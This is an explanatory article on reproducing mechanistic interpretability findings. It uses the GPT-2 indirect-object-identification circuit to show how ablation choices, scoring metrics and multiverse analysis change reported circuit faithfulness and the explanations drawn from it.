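# Reproducing Interpretability Research: Code, Prose and Mathematical Specification

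## What does it mean to reproduce an interpretability finding?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Its designers choose how it learns but do not know in advance what it will learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for causal explanations in terms of a network's internal parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into source code that a person can read.

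The work needed to reproduce an interpretability finding depends on what the original team claimed and what it released. Most of the claims are about transformers, the type of network that current language models run on.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position as it works through its layers. A standard layer has two components. Its attention heads, which operate in parallel, move information from one token position to another. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey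 of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have added their share. (The equation omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and from these it derives the probability of each possible next token. Any number or vector that the model computes along the way is an activation.

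Because each component only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can ask what a single head contributed. But efficient code usually joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, so it never stores each head's contribution separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix, then summing, gives exactly the same result. Either version works for someone who only needs the model's output, but editing one head's contribution requires the version that computes it separately.

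### What the findings claim

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The usual evidence for a circuit is its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on that task when run on its own. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey of interpretability methods, lists as a limitation that a circuit is relative to a specific behaviour, a metric and a contrast between inputs. A claim to have found "the circuit for task T" is therefore incomplete without all three.

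Attribution methods support a more modest claim. They score each input feature, such as a pixel or a token, by how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map, for instance, uses gradients to estimate how sensitive an image classifier's prediction is to each pixel. High scores on the pixels of a dog's ear suggest that the ear mattered to the prediction, but they don't show how the network used it.

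A learned feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space of possible vectors, that corresponds to some concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation should change the behaviour associated with the concept. A feature can meet both requirements without being the only way the model represents the concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. An attribution graph is a diagram of which such features influenced which others while the model produced one output.

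Other findings are localised facts, which claim that a particular component stores or retrieves a piece of knowledge. Barez and colleagues' example is an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris. The supporting experiment, causal tracing, adds random noise to the model's input vectors so that it no longer gives the correct answer, then restores original activations at chosen places to see which ones recover it. Such an experiment can identify one real causal pathway and miss others that have the same effect.

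### Three ways to check

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) defines reproducibility as the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusions by following the original investigators' documentation. "The same" can be strict or loose here. The second team may get an identical outcome, get a different outcome that supports the same analysis, or share only the final interpretation. If one team measures a circuit's faithfulness at 87 per cent and another at 82, both may still conclude that the circuit explains most of the behaviour. The second team has then reproduced the finding if the finding is that conclusion, but not if it is the exact percentage.

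Researchers use "reproduce" for at least three activities that supply different evidence.

A rerun executes the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. Success shows that the released material generates the published result, but not that the code implements the method in the paper, since a bug will usually give the same wrong answer twice. Gundersen describes the weakest case, running the same program on the same hardware, as one where the only change is that "someone else pushes a button". Using a different computer with different supporting software makes the test slightly better. When a rerun fails, the likely causes are mundane, such as a missing file, an unrecorded random seed or a library that has since changed, so the underlying claim may still be sound.

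In a reimplementation, a second team writes new code from the published description, without relying on the original code, and compares results. If the results agree, the description was complete enough to work from, at least where it mattered, and the finding does not depend on a quirk of the original code. If they disagree, the description may be incomplete, or there may be an error in the original code or the new code. Without the original code, the second team often cannot tell which.

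A generalisation test applies the same method to a different model, dataset or task. Success widens the claim, but failure does not necessarily count against the original result, which may still be true of the original network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the criterion for success is unsettled because two models can have "the same" circuit in several senses. Their components might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a team would learn very little from finding that head 6 of layer 9 does something else in a second model. Searching the whole model for any head with the right function could settle whether the functional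 claim carries over.

Authors use the term "reproducible" differently. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call a method reproducible when it consistently identifies the same mechanisms across runs and remains robust to perturbations. This is a much stricter standard than getting the same result from a rerun, because it also requires generalisation.

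### What the first team shares

Gundersen also sorts reproduction attempts by the documentation that the second team has to work with.

| Level | Available material | What a second team can do |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | Text only | Write new code and find or build its own data |
| R2 Code | Text and code | Run the original code on other data |
| R3 Data | Text and data | Write new code and run it on the original data |
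| R4 Experiment | Text, code and data | Rerun everything, or set the code aside and reimplement |

The numbering varies between papers. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) uses R1 for the same implementation on the same data, which is near the opposite end of Gundersen's scale.

Having more of the original material makes agreement easier to reach but less informative about how far the finding extends, a trade-off that Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*. The same code on the same data will probably return the same result, including any error or bias in either. If new code on new data leads to the same conclusion, that is evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on the original code or data. This is not a reason to withhold code, because a team that has all the material can choose to ignore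 part of it. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that whoever writes the new code in an R3 attempt has to make assumptions, because an article cannot cover every design decision, and that differences in code, hardware and supporting software can all change the output.

Reproducing an interpretability finding also requires access to the trained network, which the four levels don't list separately. A team that has the paper, the code and every prompt may still be unable to check a claim about a company's private model, because the experiment requires reading and changing the model's activations.

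### Why the method so often lives in the code

A language model is a program, and an interpretability experiment usually modifies that program, so the object of study is not separate from the apparatus as it is in many sciences. The researcher overwrites an internal tensor (a named array of numbers in the program) and lets the computation continue. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) chose mechanistic interpretability as a testbed for automated checking partly because its claims concern concrete mechanisms and interventions that others can run and test directly.

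The basic operation is ablation, which replaces an activation with another value in order to remove the information it carries. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the ablation of everything outside a circuit $C$ as

$$F(x) = M(x \mid do(a = \tilde{a})), \quad a \notin C$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the input, $a$ an activation and $\tilde{a}$ its replacement. The *do* notation comes from causal inference and marks an intervention. The model processes $x$ as usual but uses $\tilde{a}$ wherever it would have used $a$, so later components compute from the altered value. $F(x)$ is the resulting output. If $F(x)$ stays close to the ordinary output $M(x)$, the circuit is faithful.

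The formula is correct and nobody could run it. Suppose a paper reports that its authors "mean-ablated every head outside the circuit", so that $\tilde{a}$ is an average activation. A programmer who wants to repeat this still has to decide at least the following:

- **Which tensor is "the head".** It could be the head's finished contribution to the residual stream or one of the intermediate vectors that go into it. The replacement might also reach every later component, or only some of them.
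- **Which prompts supply the average, and how many.** Averaging removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever they share. If all of them are English sentences that end just before a name, the average still carries the information that a name comes next.
- **Whether each token position gets its own average.** Imagine a head that outputs a single number, and two reference prompts of two tokens each, with outputs of 2 and 6 for one prompt and 4 and 8 for the other. Position by position, the replacement values are 3 and 7. Pooled, the value is 5 everywhere.
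- **Which positions to overwrite.** The circuit may include a head only at the final token, in which case its activity at earlier tokens could count as inside or outside.
- **How to score the output.** The score might use logits, probabilities, or the gap between a right and a wrong answer, and the programmer must then combine it somehow across prompts.

Miller and colleagues sort the choices within an ablation into six categories and treat the scoring metric as another. Other terms also cover more than one procedure. Activation patching is ablation in which the replacement value comes from running the model on a different input. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores one activation from the clean prompt, to measure how much of the behaviour returns. Other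 researchers run the model on the clean prompt and insert activations from the corrupted one, to measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Both procedures fit the formula, but they test different things.

Code defines the method in the sense that a program will not run until someone has settled every item on the list, though that person may be the author of a software library whose default nobody looked at. Gundersen calls written language "a poor replacement for code", citing its imprecision and the page limits on scientific papers. Mathematics can in principle do better than prose. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) writes out the transformer's computation step by step to state exactly where its experiments edit it. Such an account can be a specification, a statement of a method complete enough that two people following it would compute the same thing. The one-line formula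 above becomes a specification only after someone has written down the model, the activations, the replacement values and the score.

### Why two results disagree

When a second team's numbers differ from the first team's, the cause may be the description, the code or the networks. Distinguishing these causes matters because each calls for a different response.

A free parameter is a choice that the published description leaves open but that anyone implementing the method must make. If a paper specifies only "mean ablation", one team may average activations separately at each position while another averages across all positions, and both have followed the paper. The remedy is a fuller description, preferably with the result under each reasonable choice.

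In a paper-code discrepancy, the released code does not do what the paper states. Here the paper specifies a separate average for each position, but the code computes one average across all positions. Someone who reads only the paper cannot notice this. Bai and colleagues include such discrepancies among the failures that running the code can expose. Someone then has to establish which version produced the published numbers and whether the conclusion holds under the other. Gundersen and colleagues' catalogue of replication problems has a single entry for experimental setups that are either undescribed or different from the article. For reproduction, these are separate faults because a reader has to guess at a missing description but would confidently follow a wrong one.

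The remaining possibility is a real difference between models. The same procedure, fully specified and correctly coded, gives different answers on two networks because the networks work differently, which is a discovery about the networks. Even a small difference between models might be enough to cause this. Trott's definition of a model instance includes the architecture, the initial weights and the training data, so two networks with identical designs and data are different instances if training started from different random numbers.

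A change of random seed can fall into different categories, depending on what the seed controls. The seed that selects which prompts to average over is a free parameter of the method, as is the seed that initializes an SAE, but changing the seed that sets the language model's starting weights creates a new object of study. A team that writes new code and also switches models cannot tell from a mismatch alone which kind of disagreement it has found. To find out, it has to run the new code on the original model or the original code on the new model.

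## How do small choices in an ablation change a circuit's score?

Miller and colleagues call the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit the most studied language model circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They published their code, and other researchers have since measured the same circuit in the same model. The scores range from 22 per cent to well over 100 per cent because the researchers used different procedures.

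### The task and the circuit

A typical IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names. Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where the final A is the answer. The example above is ABBA, and swapping its first two names makes it BABA. Each prompt's score is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts and gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3 per cent of them.

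The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. An attention head assigns a weight to each token so far and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. In Wang and colleagues' account, several heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has appeared twice and record where. Four S-Inhibition Heads carry that information to the end of the prompt, where it steers three Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

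Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little unless the Name Movers are disabled. When the team ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. In an appendix, the team describes its selection of the eight backups as arbitrary. It chose the heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, and it says the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

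### What path patching holds fixed

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so a large effect could mean that the head acts on the output itself or that it feeds another head that does. Path patching isolates the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a receiver, which is either the final state of the residual stream or an input to a later head. It takes four runs:

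1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on a matching "ABC" prompt, which has the same template but three unrelated names, and store those activations too.
3. Run the IOI prompt again, giving the sender its ABC output and freezing every other head at its stored IOI output. Record the value that results at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with the recorded value inserted at the receiver, and measure the change in logit difference.

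In the third run, the frozen heads cannot pass on any of the sender's influence, but the MLPs between sender and receiver recompute from the altered stream, so their reaction counts as part of the sender's "direct" effect. According to the appendix, layer normalisation also recomputes, and the team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Miller and colleagues explain that the MLPs are not frozen because IOI consists of moving information between tokens, which only attention heads can do. A second team that froze the MLPs too could reasonably call its method path patching, but it would be measuring a different effect.

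### Where the 87 per cent comes from

Wang and colleagues tested the finished circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, along with the circuit's own heads at every token position where the circuit does not use them. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's performance.

The replacement values were averages over ABC prompts, in which no name repeats. The team averaged separately for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. They had first averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, but these all repeat a name, so ablating the heads that detect the repetition had little effect.

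The main text does not give the number of prompts behind each average, but Miller and colleagues put it at around seven per template. The public implementation appears to divide the requested number of prompts among all 15 templates, so a request for 100 would leave fewer than seven for each. The published experiments used a different codebase, but if it divided prompts the same way, that would explain the small number.

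The team left all of the model's MLPs intact when scoring the circuit, so the 87 per cent is the score for 26 heads working with those MLPs. When the team knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model's logit difference dropped to −1.1, so it preferred the wrong name.

A high score did not show that the circuit was complete either. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit the paper proposes. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether the two stayed close. The two did for random sets of heads, but a search for damaging sets found some that left them as much as 3.09 apart.

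### Six choices

In 2024 Miller and colleagues changed several of the six choices in their scheme to see what happened to the IOI score.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt | Mean over ABC prompts |
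| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

*Component type* is whether the ablation targets nodes, edges or whole paths. A node is a component such as a head, and an edge is the connection from one component to one later component. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. A whole path is a chain of edges from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.

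*Direction* and *set* combine into four tests with different signs of success. On a clean prompt, ablating everything outside a good circuit should preserve performance, while ablating the circuit itself should make performance collapse. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring back the right answer, while restoring everything else should not. Ablating everything outside the circuit and restoring the circuit both compare the circuit with the full model, but restoring is a looser test because the restored activations can also influence the output through connections that the circuit does not include.

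Miller and colleagues classified seven earlier studies by these choices and found that no two made all the same ones. A study of how GPT-2 small completes year ranges and one of how a larger model recalls athletes' sports differed only in whether they distinguished token positions.

### What moved the IOI score

The largest change came from ablating edges instead of nodes. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a diagram of connections but tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, whether or not the diagram includes it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the diagram, using the same kind of averages and the specified positions, the score rose to close to 150 per cent. That is a worse match to the full model than 87 per cent, because the isolated circuit favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model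 does. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because the edge test best represents the original hypothesis.

Resample ablation, which replaces the averages with activations from individual ABC prompts, systematically lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also consistently lowered the score.

The score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in each average, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. These traces fade as the sample grows. The score also depended on name order, and was higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts.

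Two other measurements of the circuit were below 87 per cent. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it as 1,041 edges, this time including the connections to and from MLPs. On prompts from a single template, their version had a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model. Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that resamples activations along every path that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The circuit kept 50 per cent of the logit difference with all the MLPs left free to operate, and 22 per cent in a second version that specified the paths through the MLPs more narrowly.

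| Test of the IOI circuit | Procedure | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nodes, mean values, specified positions | 87% |
| Miller and colleagues | Edges, mean values, specified positions | Close to 150% |
| Conmy and colleagues | Edges including MLPs, one template | 79% |
| Variengien | Causal scrubbing, MLPs free | 50% |
| Variengien | Causal scrubbing, MLP paths restricted | 22% |

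Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between 87 and 50. Resampling does more damage than averaging here, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selected nodes. In the original test, for example, the Name Movers could still receive the correct output of heads that the diagram does not connect to them. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87 per cent had suggested, but did not think the new scores were low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. Both new scores were also very noisy, with a standard deviation across prompts larger than the average.

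### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Even with the ablation settled, someone still has to combine the prompts into one number. Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each quantity first and then divided. The alternative is to compute a percentage for each prompt and average those:

$$\text{ratio of averages} = \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{average of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{m_i}$$

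Two invented prompts are enough to separate them:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The ratio of averages is 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. The average of ratios is 137.5 per cent. "Logit difference recovered" could refer to either, so a reader of a paper that reported only that term could conclude that the circuit falls a little short of the model or that it greatly exceeds it.

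The two figures differ because the ratio of averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. The average of ratios weights them equally, so a prompt on which the full model barely prefers one name can distort it. For example, a third prompt with a logit difference of 0.01 in the full model and 1 in the circuit would have a ratio of 10,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues saw such outliers in the real data, some in the tens of thousands of per cent, and the average of ratios was substantially higher than the published figure.

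The ratio of averages is steadier, but errors on different prompts can cancel out. In the example, the circuit's logit difference is a quarter too low on one prompt and twice what it should be on the other, so the score of 89 per cent makes the match look closer than it is on either prompt. On the real prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

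### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so a disputed score can't be checked against it. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the true circuit is known. Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models to test ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC works from the output back towards the input, tries removing one edge at a time, and discards the edge if the output gets worse by less than a chosen threshold.

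One of the models reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For *a, x, b, x* it should return 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. To do this, one of its attention heads needs to know the position of each token, and a single edge from the input supplies that. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

- **Zero ablation** erases the positions along with everything else on the edge. The output goes wrong, so the edge belongs.
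- **Resample ablation** inserts the value from another list. Position 3 is position 3 in every list, so the head still receives what it needs. The output doesn't change, and the edge can go.

Conmy and colleagues' answer key contained the edges that zero ablation requires, but their main experiments searched with resample ablation. They scored each search by the area under a curve that compares correct edges found with wrong edges included, where 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.679 on the proportion model and 0.200 on a second model that reverses lists, but 1.000 on both when it searched with zero ablation.

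To fix the mismatch, Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation and instead changed the reference circuits to the edges that resampling requires. They also adapted two other algorithms, which had ablated nodes, to work on edges. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly, which suggests that their earlier low scores were mainly due to the mismatched comparison.

Conmy and colleagues' appendix complicates this account. They noticed that resampling could not find components that depend only on position, and they describe randomising the positional information in the corrupted inputs to address this. If the runs that scored 0.679 included this fix, the disputed edge should have mattered under resampling too, and the low score needs further explanation.

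The same choices affected ACDC's score on GPT-2 small. Measured against Wang and colleagues' circuit, ACDC scored 0.869 when it used corrupted activations and its objective was to preserve the model's full next-token distribution. Using zeros instead of corrupted activations reduced the score to 0.539. Keeping the corrupted activations but optimising the logit difference gave 0.589.

### Noise, swapped names and the choice of metric

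Researchers face similar choices when first searching for a circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied the version of patching that restores clean activations in a corrupted run. They compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds strong random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, as causal tracing does. The other swaps a key token for a similar one, such as one name for another. For IOI, they used Wang and colleagues' codebase and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

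Zhang and Nanda identified different sets of heads with noise than with swapping, whichever metric they used. Noise also made one early head that supports the right answer appear to harm it. They suspect that noise creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data and so disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the Name Movers place an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Under noise, they placed 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

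In a test of factual recall on GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. The size of this peak matters because it is the evidence that those layers store or retrieve facts. Restoring several adjacent layers at once, as the original causal tracing work did, inflated the peak further. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, it was 1.4 to 1.75 times what Zhang and Nanda got by restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects. On addition and subtraction in another model, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

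The choice of metric can hide a component. After a name swap, GPT-2 small gives the original answer an average probability of 0.03. Probability cannot fall below zero, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, so a harmful head had to remove almost all the remaining probability to be detected. One of the two Negative Name Movers lowered it by 0.022 and was missed. Logit difference has no lower bound, and both heads were detected with it.

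The choice of which name to corrupt mattered as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", no method found more than one of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, five of the six combinations of corruption and metric found all three, but the S-Inhibition Heads disappeared from the results. The two experiments trace different information through the model, so neither can find the whole circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, measuring logit difference, and trying several choices of token.

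### When a different score is not an error

Different ablations can test different claims, so a changed score need not mean that anyone made a mistake. Miller and colleagues take this view. They suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the mechanism by which GPT-2 predicts that a name should come next, and mean ablation for one that only selects between the names once the model is already predicting a name. In the Tracr example, the two versions of the circuit are correct answers to different questions.

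This works well for the replacement value, the direction and the set. It does not justify the small sample behind the averages, because an average over seven prompts only estimates the average over all ABC prompts, which is the one of interest. It also does not cover the mismatch in the IOI paper, which described its circuit with edges but tested it by ablating nodes, a looser test than the diagram required. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit described by edges should be tested on edges, and one described by token positions should be tested at those positions.

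The defence also depends on authors saying which question they chose. Wang and colleagues explained why they averaged over ABC prompts and why they kept the templates separate, so a careful reader can work out most of what their score means. But people usually quote the number without the explanation, which makes it easy to compare "87 per cent faithful" with scores for circuits that other teams tested in other ways.

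The list of heads has held up better than the percentage. Zhang and Nanda report that all the heads they detected on IOI belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, though each method missed many of the circuit's heads. The ACDC run that Conmy and colleagues feature found nine heads, all from the circuit. A more permissive run also found many heads that the IOI paper does not document, so the evidence that the listed heads belong in the circuit is stronger than the evidence that the list is complete.

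### The same circuits since 2024

The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits in several of them, including some for the docstring task, in which a model must name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Its main experiments replace activations with those from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. As Miller and colleagues asked, *Circuit Condensation* states its ablation convention and says that the circuits may not work under other rules. It uses the same convention for every comparison of circuit size.

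Name order still affects the score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports separate circuit searches on ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2. Both searches used a fast approximation to edge patching and kept 5 per cent of the edges. The ABBA circuit scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. All four scores are poor, but both circuits did better on BABA prompts, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did in the 2024 tests.

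Even the choice of faithfulness threshold can change a result. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and in one trained to withstand adversarial inputs. The two circuits were the same size at 85 per cent faithfulness, but the standard model needed a much larger circuit at thresholds closer to 100 per cent.

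Mean ablation remains in use partly because the stricter tests are hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses it to validate circuits in models trained with unusually few connections to make their circuits easier to read. The paper reports that one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy, even on its own, and leaves the full test to future work. Other responses include MIB, a shared benchmark that scores circuit-finding methods on IOI among other tasks, and a 2026 multiverse analysis that varies many choices together.

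The IOI circuit has become a reference for testing other methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls IOI the most replicated task in circuit discovery and checks six algorithms by comparing their highest-scoring heads with the published classes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the same heads to test a theory of how models compensate for ablation, because other researchers had assigned the heads' roles before the work began. That is a sound reason, since the new team could not tailor the list to its theory. The published list is a weaker standard for judging an algorithm's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues found those heads with path patching and much manual inspection. An algorithm that uses another kind of ablation may disagree with the list without being wrong.

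## How far does a circuit explanation move when every choice may vary?

Miller and colleagues mostly tested a circuit that someone else had already found. A team searching for a circuit from scratch faces the same choices, and these choices can affect which components end up in the circuit and therefore what the team says about the model. To measure that effect, researchers would need to run the search under every reasonable combination of settings and compare the resulting explanations.

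### Multiverse analysis

The procedure comes from psychology. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed that researchers list the reasonable options for each data-processing step, run the analysis under every combination and report all the results. The paper reanalysed a published pair of studies on fertility, religiosity and political attitudes. The first study had found a significant effect on religiosity, but only 7 of the 120 reasonable ways to process its data produced one.

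Even a few choices can produce many analyses. In an example from *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, three ways to measure something, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them make 36 analyses. The guide also distinguishes defensible options, each of which a researcher could justify as the only one used, from equivalent options, which researchers can reasonably treat as interchangeable. Zero ablation and resample ablation are both defensible but not always equivalent, so results may vary across a multiverse that includes both even if nothing is unstable.

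*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) introduced the method to machine learning. Its first case study found that claims about which training algorithm works best depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

### Mahale's grid

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied multiverse analysis to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using only options from published implementations. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis plan in a timestamped public record before the main run.

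| Choice | Options | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | 7 | What the search measures when it scores an edge |
| Ablation | 7 | What replaces the activation on an edge |
| Corruption | 4 | How the contrasting prompts differ from the originals |
| Evaluation metric | 4 | How to judge the circuit |
| Threshold | 3 | How strict a standard decides the circuit's size |
| Prompt variant | 2 | Which version of the prompts to use |
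| Seed | 5 | Which prompts the program samples |

Two of the seven ablations never use a corrupted prompt, and the other five can each be paired with any of four corruptions, which gives 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 options. Multiplying by the number of objectives, prompt variants and seeds gives 1,540 searches. Each search gives 12 results, one for each pairing of metric and threshold, for a total of 18,480 combinations.

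Mahale could not run every combination because all 220 searches with one of the seven objectives crashed. The error was in the code of the software library, which documents that objective and offers it to users. Miller and colleagues released the library, and IOI is its standard task. Mahale did not fix the error because the library itself was being tested. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, so the results cover the other 7,561.

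### From circuits to statements

Mahale studied IOI because of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A circuit could serve as that description, but an auditor would expect a second analyst with the same model and tool to file a compatible one.

To compare filings, Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns each circuit into a short structured statement. In the main version, the statement gives where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale did not use a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with variation in the circuits.

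The comparison of the circuits themselves uses Jaccard overlap, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(C_i, C_j) = \frac{|C_i \cap C_j|}{|C_i \cup C_j|}$$

Two circuits of 10 edges with 5 in common have an overlap of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. For the statements, Mahale computes a flip rate. It is the chance that two combinations, picked at random, disagree about what to file:

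$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

$N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ the number that lead to statement $c$, so each term in the sum is the chance that both picks give $c$. If three of five combinations lead to "early" and two to "late", the terms are 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3 and 2/5 × 1/4 = 0.1, and $F$ is 1 − 0.4, or 60 per cent. With nine statements, $F$ cannot go much above 89 per cent, the value for an even split.

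### How much the statements changed

The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1 per cent of the combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5 per cent. The two statements contradict each other about where in the model the behaviour arises. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible combinations agree on it, and even the loosest version of that rule requires 80 per cent agreement.

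The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its edges. The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged in size from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1 per cent, and about 18 per cent of pairs combine those two sizes. Low overlap therefore does not always mean that two searches ranked different edges as most important.

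Mahale then asked how much a regulator could gain by fixing one choice for everybody:

| Choice fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

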